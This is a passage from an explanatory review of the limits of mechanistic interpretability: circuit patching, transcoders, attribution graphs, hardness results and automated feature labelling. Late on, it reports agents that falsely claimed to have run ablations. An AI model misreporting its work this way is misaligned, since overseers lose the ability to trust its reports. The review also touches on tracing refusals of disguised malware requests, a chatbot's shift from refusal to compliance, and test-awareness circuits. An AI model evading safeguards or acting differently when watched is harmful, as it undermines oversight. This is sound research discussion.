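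Applying the correction in several small steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier fixes used only the curvature at the component, which was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the whole network. The largest model Zhang and Wang tested had nine billion parameters, so it is unclear how large the errors are in leading models.

### Parts that stand in for one another

Even exact patching can mislead when a network has backup components. Suppose either of two components is enough to produce the right answer. Switching off only one doesn't change the answer, because the other still works. Testing them separately would suggest that neither matters, although switching off both would destroy the behaviour.

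ACDC would not miss both, because it leaves A off when it tests B. But its circuit would contain only B, or only A if it had tested B first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a review of the field, lists this sensitivity to order among the algorithm's weaknesses.

Researchers can also run the test in reverse, starting from the second prompt and restoring one component to its value from the first. Restoring either A or B now brings back the right answer, so both look important. If the behaviour needs both A and B, switching off either one destroys it, and restoring only one does not bring it back. The two tests together can therefore show how a pair of components is related, provided researchers know which pair to examine.

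In a well-known 2022 experiment on GPT-2 Small, Kevin Wang and colleagues switched off the attention heads that copy a name to the end of a sentence, and other heads that had contributed little before began copying it instead. Barez and colleagues still cite redundant pathways as one reason it is hard to find a circuit that is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. They estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour.

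Searching for such effects systematically is again hard because there are so many combinations. A model with 10,000 components has 50 million pairs and about 167 billion groups of three. Zhang and Wang's correction does not cover joint effects, because measuring them would take a number of calculations proportional to the square of the number of components. This omission affects measures of a whole circuit, though they point out that it does not affect the ranking of individual components. A ranking can therefore be accurate while a claim about what the top 50 components do together is wrong.

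Another approach uses gradient descent to learn which parts of the network can be removed together without changing the behaviour. According to Barez and colleagues, these methods usually find smaller circuits than patching, but the results can depend on chance and on training settings such as the learning rate. The number of possible groups of components doubles with every added component, and some versions of the search are provably hard, so faster computers will not fully solve the search problem.

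### Replacement models

A circuit of attention heads and whole layers of neurons is hard to interpret because each component does many things. Features from a sparse autoencoder are easier to interpret but harder to connect into a circuit. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explained in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that these features typically combine a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Tracing one feature's effect on another through all those neurons can produce a circuit too large to analyze.

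Their solution was the transcoder, which learns to imitate a layer of neurons. An autoencoder reproduces the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder reads a layer's input h and predicts its output:

z = σ(W₁h + b₁), output ≈ W₂z + b₂.

Here z is a list of feature activations that are nearly all zero, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and the other letters stand for learned weights and constants. Researchers can then trace effects through a few features instead of thousands of neurons.

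Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic extended the idea in *Circuit Tracing*. In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer but can write to the output of that layer and every later one. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that when each layer has a separate transcoder, a feature that lasts through several layers tends to appear as several nodes, which a cross-layer transcoder can combine. When a model had to complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a path of seven steps, all Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version needed only features in the first layer.

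The circuit found with the cross-layer transcoder is simpler than the network itself. Separate transcoders for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer transcoder did not show this. If the features also reinforce each other in the original model, the simpler circuit misrepresents how the model reaches its answer.

Researchers can build a replacement model by replacing all the layers of neurons with transcoder features and leaving attention unchanged. The best replacement for an 18-layer language model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher.

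A substitute that disagrees with the original model half the time is a poor basis for an explanation, so for each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one at every layer and token position. They also fix the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their values from the original run. The result matches the original model's output exactly, but only because they have added the errors back, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

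### Attribution graphs

With attention and rescaling fixed, researchers can draw an attribution graph, which shows how the tokens in the prompt lead to one output token through active features. The strength of a connection is the source feature's activation multiplied by a weight, and the connections into a feature add up to its total input. For example, a feature might receive 0.8 from a feature for the word "Digital", 0.5 from a feature for acronyms and 0.3 from an error node, which represents something the transcoder failed to reproduce. The total input is 1.6, and nearly a fifth of it is unexplained.

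In one of the team's examples, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path passes through features that promote its word's first letter, and all three lead to features that promote "DAG".

Full graphs are too large to read, because even a short prompt can have millions of connections. An algorithm prunes them by keeping the nodes and connections that most influence the output. A graph's completeness score is the share of the input to its nodes that does not come from errors, with more weight on influential nodes. For another acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 and one with 55 nodes scored 0.70.

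The transcoder's reconstruction errors are substantial, averaging 11.5% with 10 million features on the 18-layer model and 21.7% with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. One graph that the team presents as representative has a completeness score of 0.80, but only 61% of the influence on its output starts at the prompt, and the rest starts at error nodes.

Experiments on the original model partly support the graphs. When the team switched off one feature and measured the change in another, the effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. This makes the graphs a good source of hypotheses, though researchers still have to test each one.

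Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion article, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are success cases. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the proportion could be quite different for a random sample of user prompts.

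### What the graphs leave out

Like the neuron circuits, attribution graphs do not explain why an attention head attends to one position rather than another, and this is a large gap. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a text in which the name "Aunt Sally" appears once, followed later by "Aunt" alone. The model predicts "Sally", but the graph shows only that this came from the earlier "Sally". It omits the key step, in which attention finds the word that followed the earlier "Aunt". Similarly, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

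Attention is hard to explain because each attention score depends on a pair of positions, and therefore on pairs of features. In Haiku, about 235 features are active at each token, which gives up to 55,000 pairs for every two positions. Barez and colleagues describe work by Draye and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned a language model to attend to fewer tokens. The model performed nearly as well as the original, and its attribution graphs became easier to analyse. Barez and colleagues still list how to model attention patterns with cross-layer transcoders as an open question.

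Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a famous name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them. To find these features, the researchers had to compare prompts about Jordan with prompts about the unknown "Michael Batkin", a method that works only when someone already suspects what might be missing.

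Errors can hide a mechanism that matters for safety. When the researchers disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, Haiku refused. They could not trace what had caused the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Developers most need explanations for unusual prompts like this one, but such prompts are unlike the text the transcoder was trained on.

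### From one token to a whole conversation

An attribution graph explains one output token, whereas an AI agent may write thousands while it reads files and uses tools. A full graph takes roughly one backward pass per active feature in the context. At 235 active features per token, a 10,000-token context has 2.35 million. Researchers can reduce the computation by following only the most influential features. But a 5,000-token answer would still need 5,000 graphs, and together they might not show why the agent adopted its plan.

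Explaining only some of the tokens can reduce the work. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces circuits for selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and combines them into a compact graph for each sentence. The result depends on choosing the right tokens.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, build graphs from turn-averaged features, each of which describes a whole conversation turn rather than a single token. For a 250-token conversation with ten turns, this reduces the possible nodes across four layers from 128,000 to about 5,000.

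They applied this to a 14-turn conversation from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The chatbot first refused requests, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The researchers built the graph by running the conversation through Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, so it shows how Qwen processed the text, not how the original chatbot came to write it. They pruned the graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million connections to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 connections, then traced a path through it by hand. Features for safety disclaimers and nuclear weapons in earlier turns led to one for attempts to override safety rules, and then to one for repetitive text. Ordinary features led instead to "JSON" and "chemical compound names", which did not help explain the conversation.

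This account of how Qwen could arrive at such text is plausible and covers a much longer exchange than earlier graphs did, but the evidence for it is weaker. The team tested its graphs with interventions on conversations of two, four and six turns. The predictions became less accurate as the conversations grew longer, probably because longer texts contain more of the joint and indirect effects that a linear estimate omits.

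Another experiment used a system prompt of 12 paragraphs and eight questions, each aimed at one paragraph. The targeted paragraph's share of the influence was always higher than with a neutral question, but only by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. For a multiplication question, the share of the paragraph about mathematics rose from 6.2% with the neutral question to 7.0%. The 7.0% figure alone would not have shown that this paragraph was the relevant one.

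Other researchers trace influence between pieces of text and leave the network's internal parts out of the explanation. *Tokengeist* (2026) does this for conversations with agents. It warns that a method may stop at a recent summary the assistant wrote and miss the source behind it. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) describes a method by Pan and colleagues (2026) that addresses this problem by following influence back through the intermediate tokens the model generated. Such methods could help identify the document that led an agent to delete a file, but they would not show how the model used the document to reach that decision.

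### What more computing power could fix

Barez and colleagues conclude that fine-grained methods such as circuit discovery can require impractical amounts of computing power for leading models. Their main example is training cross-layer transcoders, which they consider intractable for such models. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that this training takes 210 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, for the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and 3,844 hours for the nine-billion-parameter version, which a thousand chips could finish in under four hours.

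However, the computing time grew 18-fold between these two models, or roughly with the square of their size. At that rate, a model 100 times as large as the second would need about 38 million chip-hours, or more than five months on 10,000 chips. This projection is rough because it relies on two estimates that also assume different numbers of features and amounts of training data. It suggests that the largest developers could afford a transcoder for a leading model, but few others could.

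Arora and colleagues trace circuits through a model's own neurons, which takes less compute because it doesn't require a transcoder. They repeated some of their analyses on Qwen3 32B. But their method also keeps attention patterns fixed, so, like tracing with transcoders, it doesn't explain how the model forms those patterns.

A larger transcoder also does not necessarily behave more like the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to a model and to its local replacement, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over the following layers. With larger dictionaries, the direction of the effects matched slightly less well and the errors in their size were larger. Scaling up the same design can therefore reduce the error nodes without making the account of the mechanism more accurate.

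Newer mixture-of-experts models add another difficulty, because patching one layer can change which experts the router selects in later layers. Barez and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to separate the effect of the patched activation from the effect of the new experts. Faster patching would not make these results easier to interpret.

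## Mathematical limits: hard searches and rival explanations

Today's methods for tracing circuits are fast, but none guarantees that the circuit it finds is the smallest, or that no other would fit equally well. Theorists have proved that no fast algorithm can always find the smallest circuit, given a widely believed assumption about computation. In tiny networks, where researchers can check every possibility, they have found a huge number of explanations that pass the same tests.

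### Searches that no fast algorithm can always solve

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) states the search for circuits as exact mathematical queries and proves how hard they are. The basic query concerns a sufficient circuit, a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when the rest is removed. The circuit must do this for one input in the local version of the query and for every possible input in the global version. The proofs cover multilayer perceptrons, which have layers of neurons but no attention. Transformers also contain such layers, so attention is unlikely to make the worst cases easier.

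| What the researcher wants to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The smallest circuit that is sufficient for one input | Intractable |
| The smallest circuit that is sufficient for every input | Intractable |
| The smallest set of neurons whose removal changes the output | Intractable |
| The smallest set of neurons to patch to get a chosen output | Intractable |
| A sufficient circuit with at least one neuron it cannot lose | Tractable |
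| Neurons that respond to every input on one list and none on another | Tractable |

"Intractable" means that no algorithm can always find the answer in polynomial time unless P = NP. Polynomial time grows like a fixed power of the network's size n, such as n³, rather than like 2ⁿ. P is the set of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the set of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Checking a proposed local circuit takes one run of the reduced network, but a network with 300 neurons has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible sets of neurons.

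Removing neurons one at a time does not always work either, because neurons can cancel each other. Suppose three neurons add 3, −3 and 1 to a score, and the circuit has to reproduce the total of 1. Removing any one of them changes the total to −2, 4 or 0, so the search stops with all three, even though the third neuron is enough by itself. With thousands of neurons, finding a smaller group with the right total is a version of the subset-sum problem, a standard example of a hard search.

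Adolfi and colleagues prove that many of the queries stay intractable even if the algorithm may return a circuit larger than the smallest one by a fixed amount or factor, or may sometimes fail. Many also stay hard when some feature of the network or circuit is small. Even a search for a circuit of 10 neurons in a network of 10,000 has about 3 × 10³³ candidate sets.

The tractable queries guarantee much less. Suppose a network has a million neurons in a fixed order, and it gives the right output when all of them are kept and a wrong one when none are. A researcher can test keeping only the first half, then continue in whichever half must contain a change from wrong to right. After about 20 tests, this finds a neuron whose removal breaks the circuit made up of it and all the neurons before it. That neuron is a useful place to intervene, but the circuit may still include hundreds of thousands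 of neurons that don't contribute to the behaviour.

### Whether the assumptions still stand

These results depend on P ≠ NP, which was still an open question when Basu and Sabin wrote about it on 28 November 2026 (*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*). A month earlier, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had independently refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that satisfiability, a standard example of a hard problem in NP, takes exponential time in the worst case (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). Satisfiability is the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true.

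Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that the refutation does not make P equal to NP. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still slower than any polynomial. The refutation also does not speed up any real search. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables, far more than any network has neurons.

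The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does weaken the case for one group of results. The proofs that a search stays hard when the circuit is small need an extra assumption, written FPT ≠ W[1]. The hypothesis implied this assumption, so its refutation removes an important argument for the assumption but does not show that the assumption is false.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation. He raised it to 96% in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). A proof of P ≠ NP, which he now thinks is not far off, would make the main hardness results unconditional. A proof that P = NP would remove the barrier in theory, but Basu and Sabin note that it might not give an algorithm fast enough to use.

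### Why trained networks may be easier

Hardness proofs concern the worst case. Some start from the clique problem, which is to find a group of points in a diagram that are all linked to one another, and turn the diagram into a network whose small circuits would reveal such a group. Training does not deliberately build networks that encode hard puzzles, and Adolfi and colleagues allow that trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier. Similarly, engineers routinely solve large satisfiability problems that arise in practice, even though no known algorithm is fast on all of them.

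The small circuits for subject-verb agreement and quotation marks are some evidence for such structure. The researchers found them with approximate methods and do not know whether smaller circuits exist. For most purposes, though, a small circuit is as useful as the smallest.

Worst-case hardness matters more when the goal is to rule out a behaviour. A claim that no other part of the network can produce the behaviour covers every input, so even checking a single candidate circuit can be infeasible. A network with 100 on-off inputs has more than 10³⁰ input combinations. Trained networks might have enough structure to make these checks feasible too, but success on local queries is weak evidence of that.

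### Several explanations for one network

Unlimited computing power would not guarantee a single answer. Consider a network that receives two numbers, a and b, each 0 or 1, and has to answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. It has four neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), h₃ = ReLU(a + b), h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1).

It then calculates

score = ½(h₁ + h₂) + ½(h₃ − 2h₄)

and answers "yes" if the score is above ¼.

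| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Score | Score from h₁ and h₂ only | Score from h₃ and h₄ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the 16 possible sets of neurons give the right answer on all four inputs, but only these two pairs need every neuron they contain. The first pair suggests that the network detects a without b or b without a. The second suggests that it counts the ones and cancels the count if there are two. The network runs both procedures side by side, so each account leaves out half of what the network does.

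The choice matters when the network receives an unfamiliar input. If a = 2 and b = 0, the first pair gives a score of 1 and the second gives 0. The whole network scores 1 and outputs "yes", so an explanation based on the second pair would predict the wrong answer.

Statisticians call a problem identifiable if only one answer fits the evidence. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable by listing every candidate explanation for small perceptrons trained on Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs and give true-or-false outputs. One network had learned the same function as the example above. They found 85 circuits that reproduced it perfectly and, on average, about 536 ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates, or roughly 45,500 combinations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not solve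 the problem, because several algorithms fitted the same network and a single algorithm could fit different parts of it.

Many of these explanations may differ only in detail, so the total probably exaggerates how much they disagree. The networks were also tiny, but larger networks are not obviously less prone to this problem, because they allow many more candidate explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that when the evidence does not single out one explanation, a larger and more complex set of candidates makes a spurious match more likely.

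### A test that any algorithm can pass

Causal abstraction is a stricter test than checking outputs. A researcher proposes an algorithm and specifies which part of the network's activations represents each of its variables. For example, the sentence "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". One proposed algorithm has a variable for whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researcher replaces the activations that supposedly hold this variable with those from a sentence in the other order. If the algorithm is right, the model should now give the other name. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these predictions that come true.

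The variable does not have to match particular neurons. An alignment map rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, the researcher swaps some of those coordinates, and the map converts the result back. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which in this test are essentially rotations.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the test becomes empty if the map can be any reversible function. Under five assumptions, a perfect map exists between any algorithm and any network:

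- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Some activation in each layer can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

The result depends mainly on the second assumption. If every input leaves a distinct trace, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. After the swap, the third assumption lets the map produce an activation that leads to the required output. The map therefore performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. Their theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

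Their experiments show that it can happen in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a reversible neural network as the map. On the task with two names, accuracy on examples the map had not seen in training was 100%, even for models with random weights. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the algorithm could still be fitted to them. A linear map came close to perfect accuracy only once the largest model was fully trained, so it tracked the model's real ability much better.

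Another experiment used a small network that compares two pairs of vectors and reports whether both pairs match or both differ. With linear maps, the intermediate results appeared harder to manipulate in the third layer, but this difference between layers disappeared with non-linear maps. In practice, a map's capacity still limits what it can fit. Even the non-linear maps reached only about 50% accuracy for one of the three proposed algorithms, probably because they were too small.

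One way out is to keep the linear restriction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do have such representations. The restriction may therefore exclude few causal variables in language models. It is still an assumption about how they store information, and a variable with a non-linear representation would be easy to miss.

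### Testing methods where there is nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to emotion, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recreates the mistake with a version of the language model BERT that has random weights. The model's averaged activations on 300 film reviews still correlated with whether the reviews were positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance.

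A correction for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations, as it would have for the salmon. Harder cases involve effects that are well above chance but no larger than in a random network, as with the sparse autoencoder features that scored equally well in trained and random Pythia models. The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network as well. If B copies give scores to compare with the trained network, then

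p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If all 20 copies do worse than the trained network, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The comparison also changes the size of the effect. Suppose guessing would give 50% accuracy, and a probe reaches 85% on the trained network and 70% on the random ones. Then only 15 of the 35 points above guessing depend on what the network learned.

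When full randomisation is not the right comparison, researchers can reset a single block of layers to test whether that block is responsible for an effect, or use a partly trained copy to find out when the effect appeared. Some of these checks take no more than one forward pass, so they are practical for large models. The checks are much less useful for choosing between explanations that both describe something real. For example, either pair of neurons in the four-neuron network would easily beat a random one.

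### Narrowing the choice

A more general way to judge explanations is to list the questions they should answer about the network, such as what happens when a certain neuron is off. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines the error of an explanation e as

L(e) = average over questions of D(the network's answer, the answer that e predicts),

where D measures the difference between the two. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has the lowest error. If a perfect explanation exists, adding questions can only reduce the number of perfect candidates. In the four-neuron example, requiring the exact score instead of the right answer eliminates both pairs and leaves only the full set of four neurons.

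Testing more interventions helps most when a network has several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour. But it takes more data, and researchers may not know which interventions would separate the mechanisms, especially if different mechanisms produce the behaviour in different contexts. If rival explanations remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them, which would be better than publishing whichever circuit the algorithm happened to return.

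Scientists often choose between rival theories by preferring the simplest. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, turn this preference into a formula. The total cost of describing a network's behaviour is

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs.

The first part measures the explanation's complexity, and the second measures its errors. Because researchers know exactly what the network computes, they can set a limit on the corrections and look for the shortest explanation within that limit. The explanation must also be detailed enough to reconstruct each component it covers to within a chosen tolerance, so that it can't match the outputs through a mechanism the network doesn't use.

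The components can differ from those in the original architecture. In one illustration, a model classifies animals and their colours with parts that seem entangled. Reorganising the model without changing its function reveals one mechanism for the animal and another for the colour, each with a much simpler description.

Brevity alone is a less reliable guide. The two pairs in the four-neuron network have the same number of neurons. Counting constants favours the first pair, because h₄ needs an extra −1, but the network relies on both pairs equally. Requiring a complete account of the components avoids this mistake, since it covers all four neurons. However, a complete account takes a lot of work in a network with billions of parameters, and finding the shortest description is itself a hard search. What counts as short also depends on the reader, as Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge.

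Researchers can also accept different explanations for different purposes, as pluralists about decomposition recommend. This is reasonable if one account helps steer a model and another helps predict its mistakes, but it does not help when two accounts serve the same purpose and disagree about an untested input, as the two pairs do when a = 2.

### When running the model is the quickest prediction

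Even a unique and correct explanation might not provide a quick way to predict behaviour. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's position millions of years ahead without simulating every moment in between. A system is computationally irreducible if no such shortcut exists and the only way to learn its future state is to let it run. *The limited upside of interpretability*, a forum post, takes this idea from ecology and argues that advanced AI agents and their environments will plausibly be irreducible. It compares work on circuits to the Human Brain Project, which it considers a failed $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from the bottom up.

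The post argues by analogy with living systems and does not prove that trained networks are irreducible. Even if they are, the main reason to want an explanation is the number of possible inputs, not speed on a single one, since running a model once already takes little compute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. An explanation that covered a large share of them at once would still be valuable, even if it took longer to apply than a run of the model.

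Irreducibility also allows some general predictions about what a system will do. Suppose a program scrambles a whole number a million times and then doubles the result. There may be no way to predict the final number without running the program, but it will be even because the last step doubles it. The post accepts that simple models can make reliable predictions of limited scope, just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

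A reader replying to the post gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. Nobody can say which moves it will make without running it, but someone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. The reader suggests that researchers might similarly find a computation that checks whether an AI is still in a test environment, then change its result and see what happens. OpenAI's researchers have since made a more modest prediction of this kind from the bracket-counting circuit in their sparse model.

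Dangerous behaviour could be harder to predict. AlphaZero is designed entirely to win, and the bracket circuit performed one simple task. But whether an agent will deceive someone during a long task may depend on many details of the agent, the person and what has happened so far. A short summary of the agent's circuits might leave out the detail that decides it.

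## Describing and checking millions of parts

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million features. A person who described one per minute, for 2,000 hours a year, would need about 280 years, or about 100 if they skipped the dead features. Researchers therefore have language models write the descriptions. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At the same rates, 34 million features would cost about $29,000 or $193,000. It is harder to check whether the descriptions are right and whether together they explain what the network does.

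### From examples to a label

The usual procedure comes from OpenAI's 2023 project *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. In the first step, as *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes it, an "explainer" model receives text with a neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. A second model then reads other text and predicts the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

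Suppose a neuron's real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 0. A prediction of 0, 0, 4 and 0 gets a perfect score of 1, because correlation ignores the overall size of the activations. A prediction of 0, 0, 4 and 4 gets 0.58.

OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and score the explanations. Over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and the method worked less well on larger models. Goodfire's agents have since written descriptions of neurons in a larger model that seem much better, though Goodfire used different tests.

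Even an accurate label of this kind describes only what activates a neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It could be preparing the model to capitalize the next word or counting sentences.

### Why a high score can mislead

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues examined 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, they compared words that fitted the explanation with words that activated the neuron. On average, a neuron activated on only 64% of the words that fitted its explanation, and the explanation covered only 50% of the words that activated the neuron. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" did not activate on "Thursday" in one sentence, and one labelled "color-related words" activated in a sentence about opening a bakery.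 Within this group, a higher score did not indicate a better explanation.

The original score missed these errors because it used only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest passages all contain "2000", so the label fits them. If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random passages mentions it is about 0.5%, so the label would almost always get a perfect score even though half of it is wrong.

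Huang and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether GPT-2 XL uses these neurons as their labels suggest. For a neuron labelled "years", they could swap activations between prompts that mention different years, such as "The year after 2023 is". They found no evidence that the neurons played this causal role.

Similar shortcuts are still in use. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), a model writes each feature's label from at most five of its strongest examples, and the check compares further positive examples with random ones. The paper sensibly presents the result only as a lightweight indication of confidence, since a label that is too broad can pass. If a feature responds only to pasta, for example, the label "food" could pass because random examples seldom involve food. A stricter check would also include examples of other foods, such as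 bread and rice.

### Agents that run experiments

Newer systems can design their own experiments instead of labelling a fixed set of examples. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), for instance, one agent looks for features linked to a concept, such as French text, and another explains them.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents explain circuits in 84 small transformers. Other researchers had trained these transformers to follow known programs, so the correct role of each of the 163 components was known in advance. The agent observed a component, proposed a role for it, and tested the proposal by intervening on the network.

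| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct type of role, out of five types | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of the description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

Three of the four models described the whole task better than its parts. They also saw examples of the network's inputs and outputs, so they could work out what it did without understanding how. The stronger models usually started with reasonable hypotheses and went wrong later, through incomplete tests or faulty code. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. But the circuits had only two components on average, so they were much easier to explain than a circuit of hundreds of neurons.

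Khan and colleagues also tried a circuit that adds three numbers, taken from an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the circuit's ten components correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right.

Giving a model more independence does not always improve its explanations. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuits that human researchers had already explained. The agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each component it analysed, but agreed with the published explanations about as often as a model that received a fixed set of results and answered once.

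Those published explanations were an unreliable answer key. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in 150 ordinary texts that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. Claude had also memorised the well-known circuit that copies names in GPT-2 Small, down to the individual heads. When Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into the experimental results for that task, accuracy fell sharply only once scrambled data made up more than 70% of the mixture. The agent was therefore using the experimental results, but it may also have relied on what it had memorised.

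One proposed check needs no answer key. If two attention heads have the same function, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. By this measure, the agent's groupings of heads were better than random ones on average, but worse than the experts'.

An agent may also misreport its own work. A talk titled *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code showed they had not. A second agent can catch this by rerunning the experiments, but the speaker says researchers do not yet have the tools to evaluate the agents that do the checking.

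### How errors combine

If an explanation relies on 50 descriptions, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is only about 8% (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). Raising that chance to 95% would require each description to be 99.9% reliable. With 95% reliable descriptions of the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit, the chance that all of them are right would be about two in a million.

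This calculation is too pessimistic for many purposes. An interpreter that misunderstands one feature for dates will probably misunderstand others, so errors may cluster, leaving more explanations with no errors. Many errors are also harmless, because an explanation can still be right when a minor unit is mislabeled. The practical question is how much worse an explanation becomes when its parts have to work together.

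Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a network by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe the method in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 project at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Suppose a network receives three numbers, and researchers hypothesize that unit A represents only whether the first number is above 3. On the input (5, 6, 7), they can then replace A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. If they hypothesize that unit C is irrelevant, they can replace its activation with one from any input. The algorithm makes as many of these replacements as the explanation allows, all at once, and measures how much worse the network performs.

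The Redwood team applied it to the induction heads of a two-layer language model in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position to decide where to attend, then copies a value from there. In the standard account of induction heads, the query depends only on the current token, the key only on the token before the position in question, and the value only on the token at that position. Scrambling the heads' outputs raised the model's loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The team then tested how much of this damage each version of the explanation avoided:

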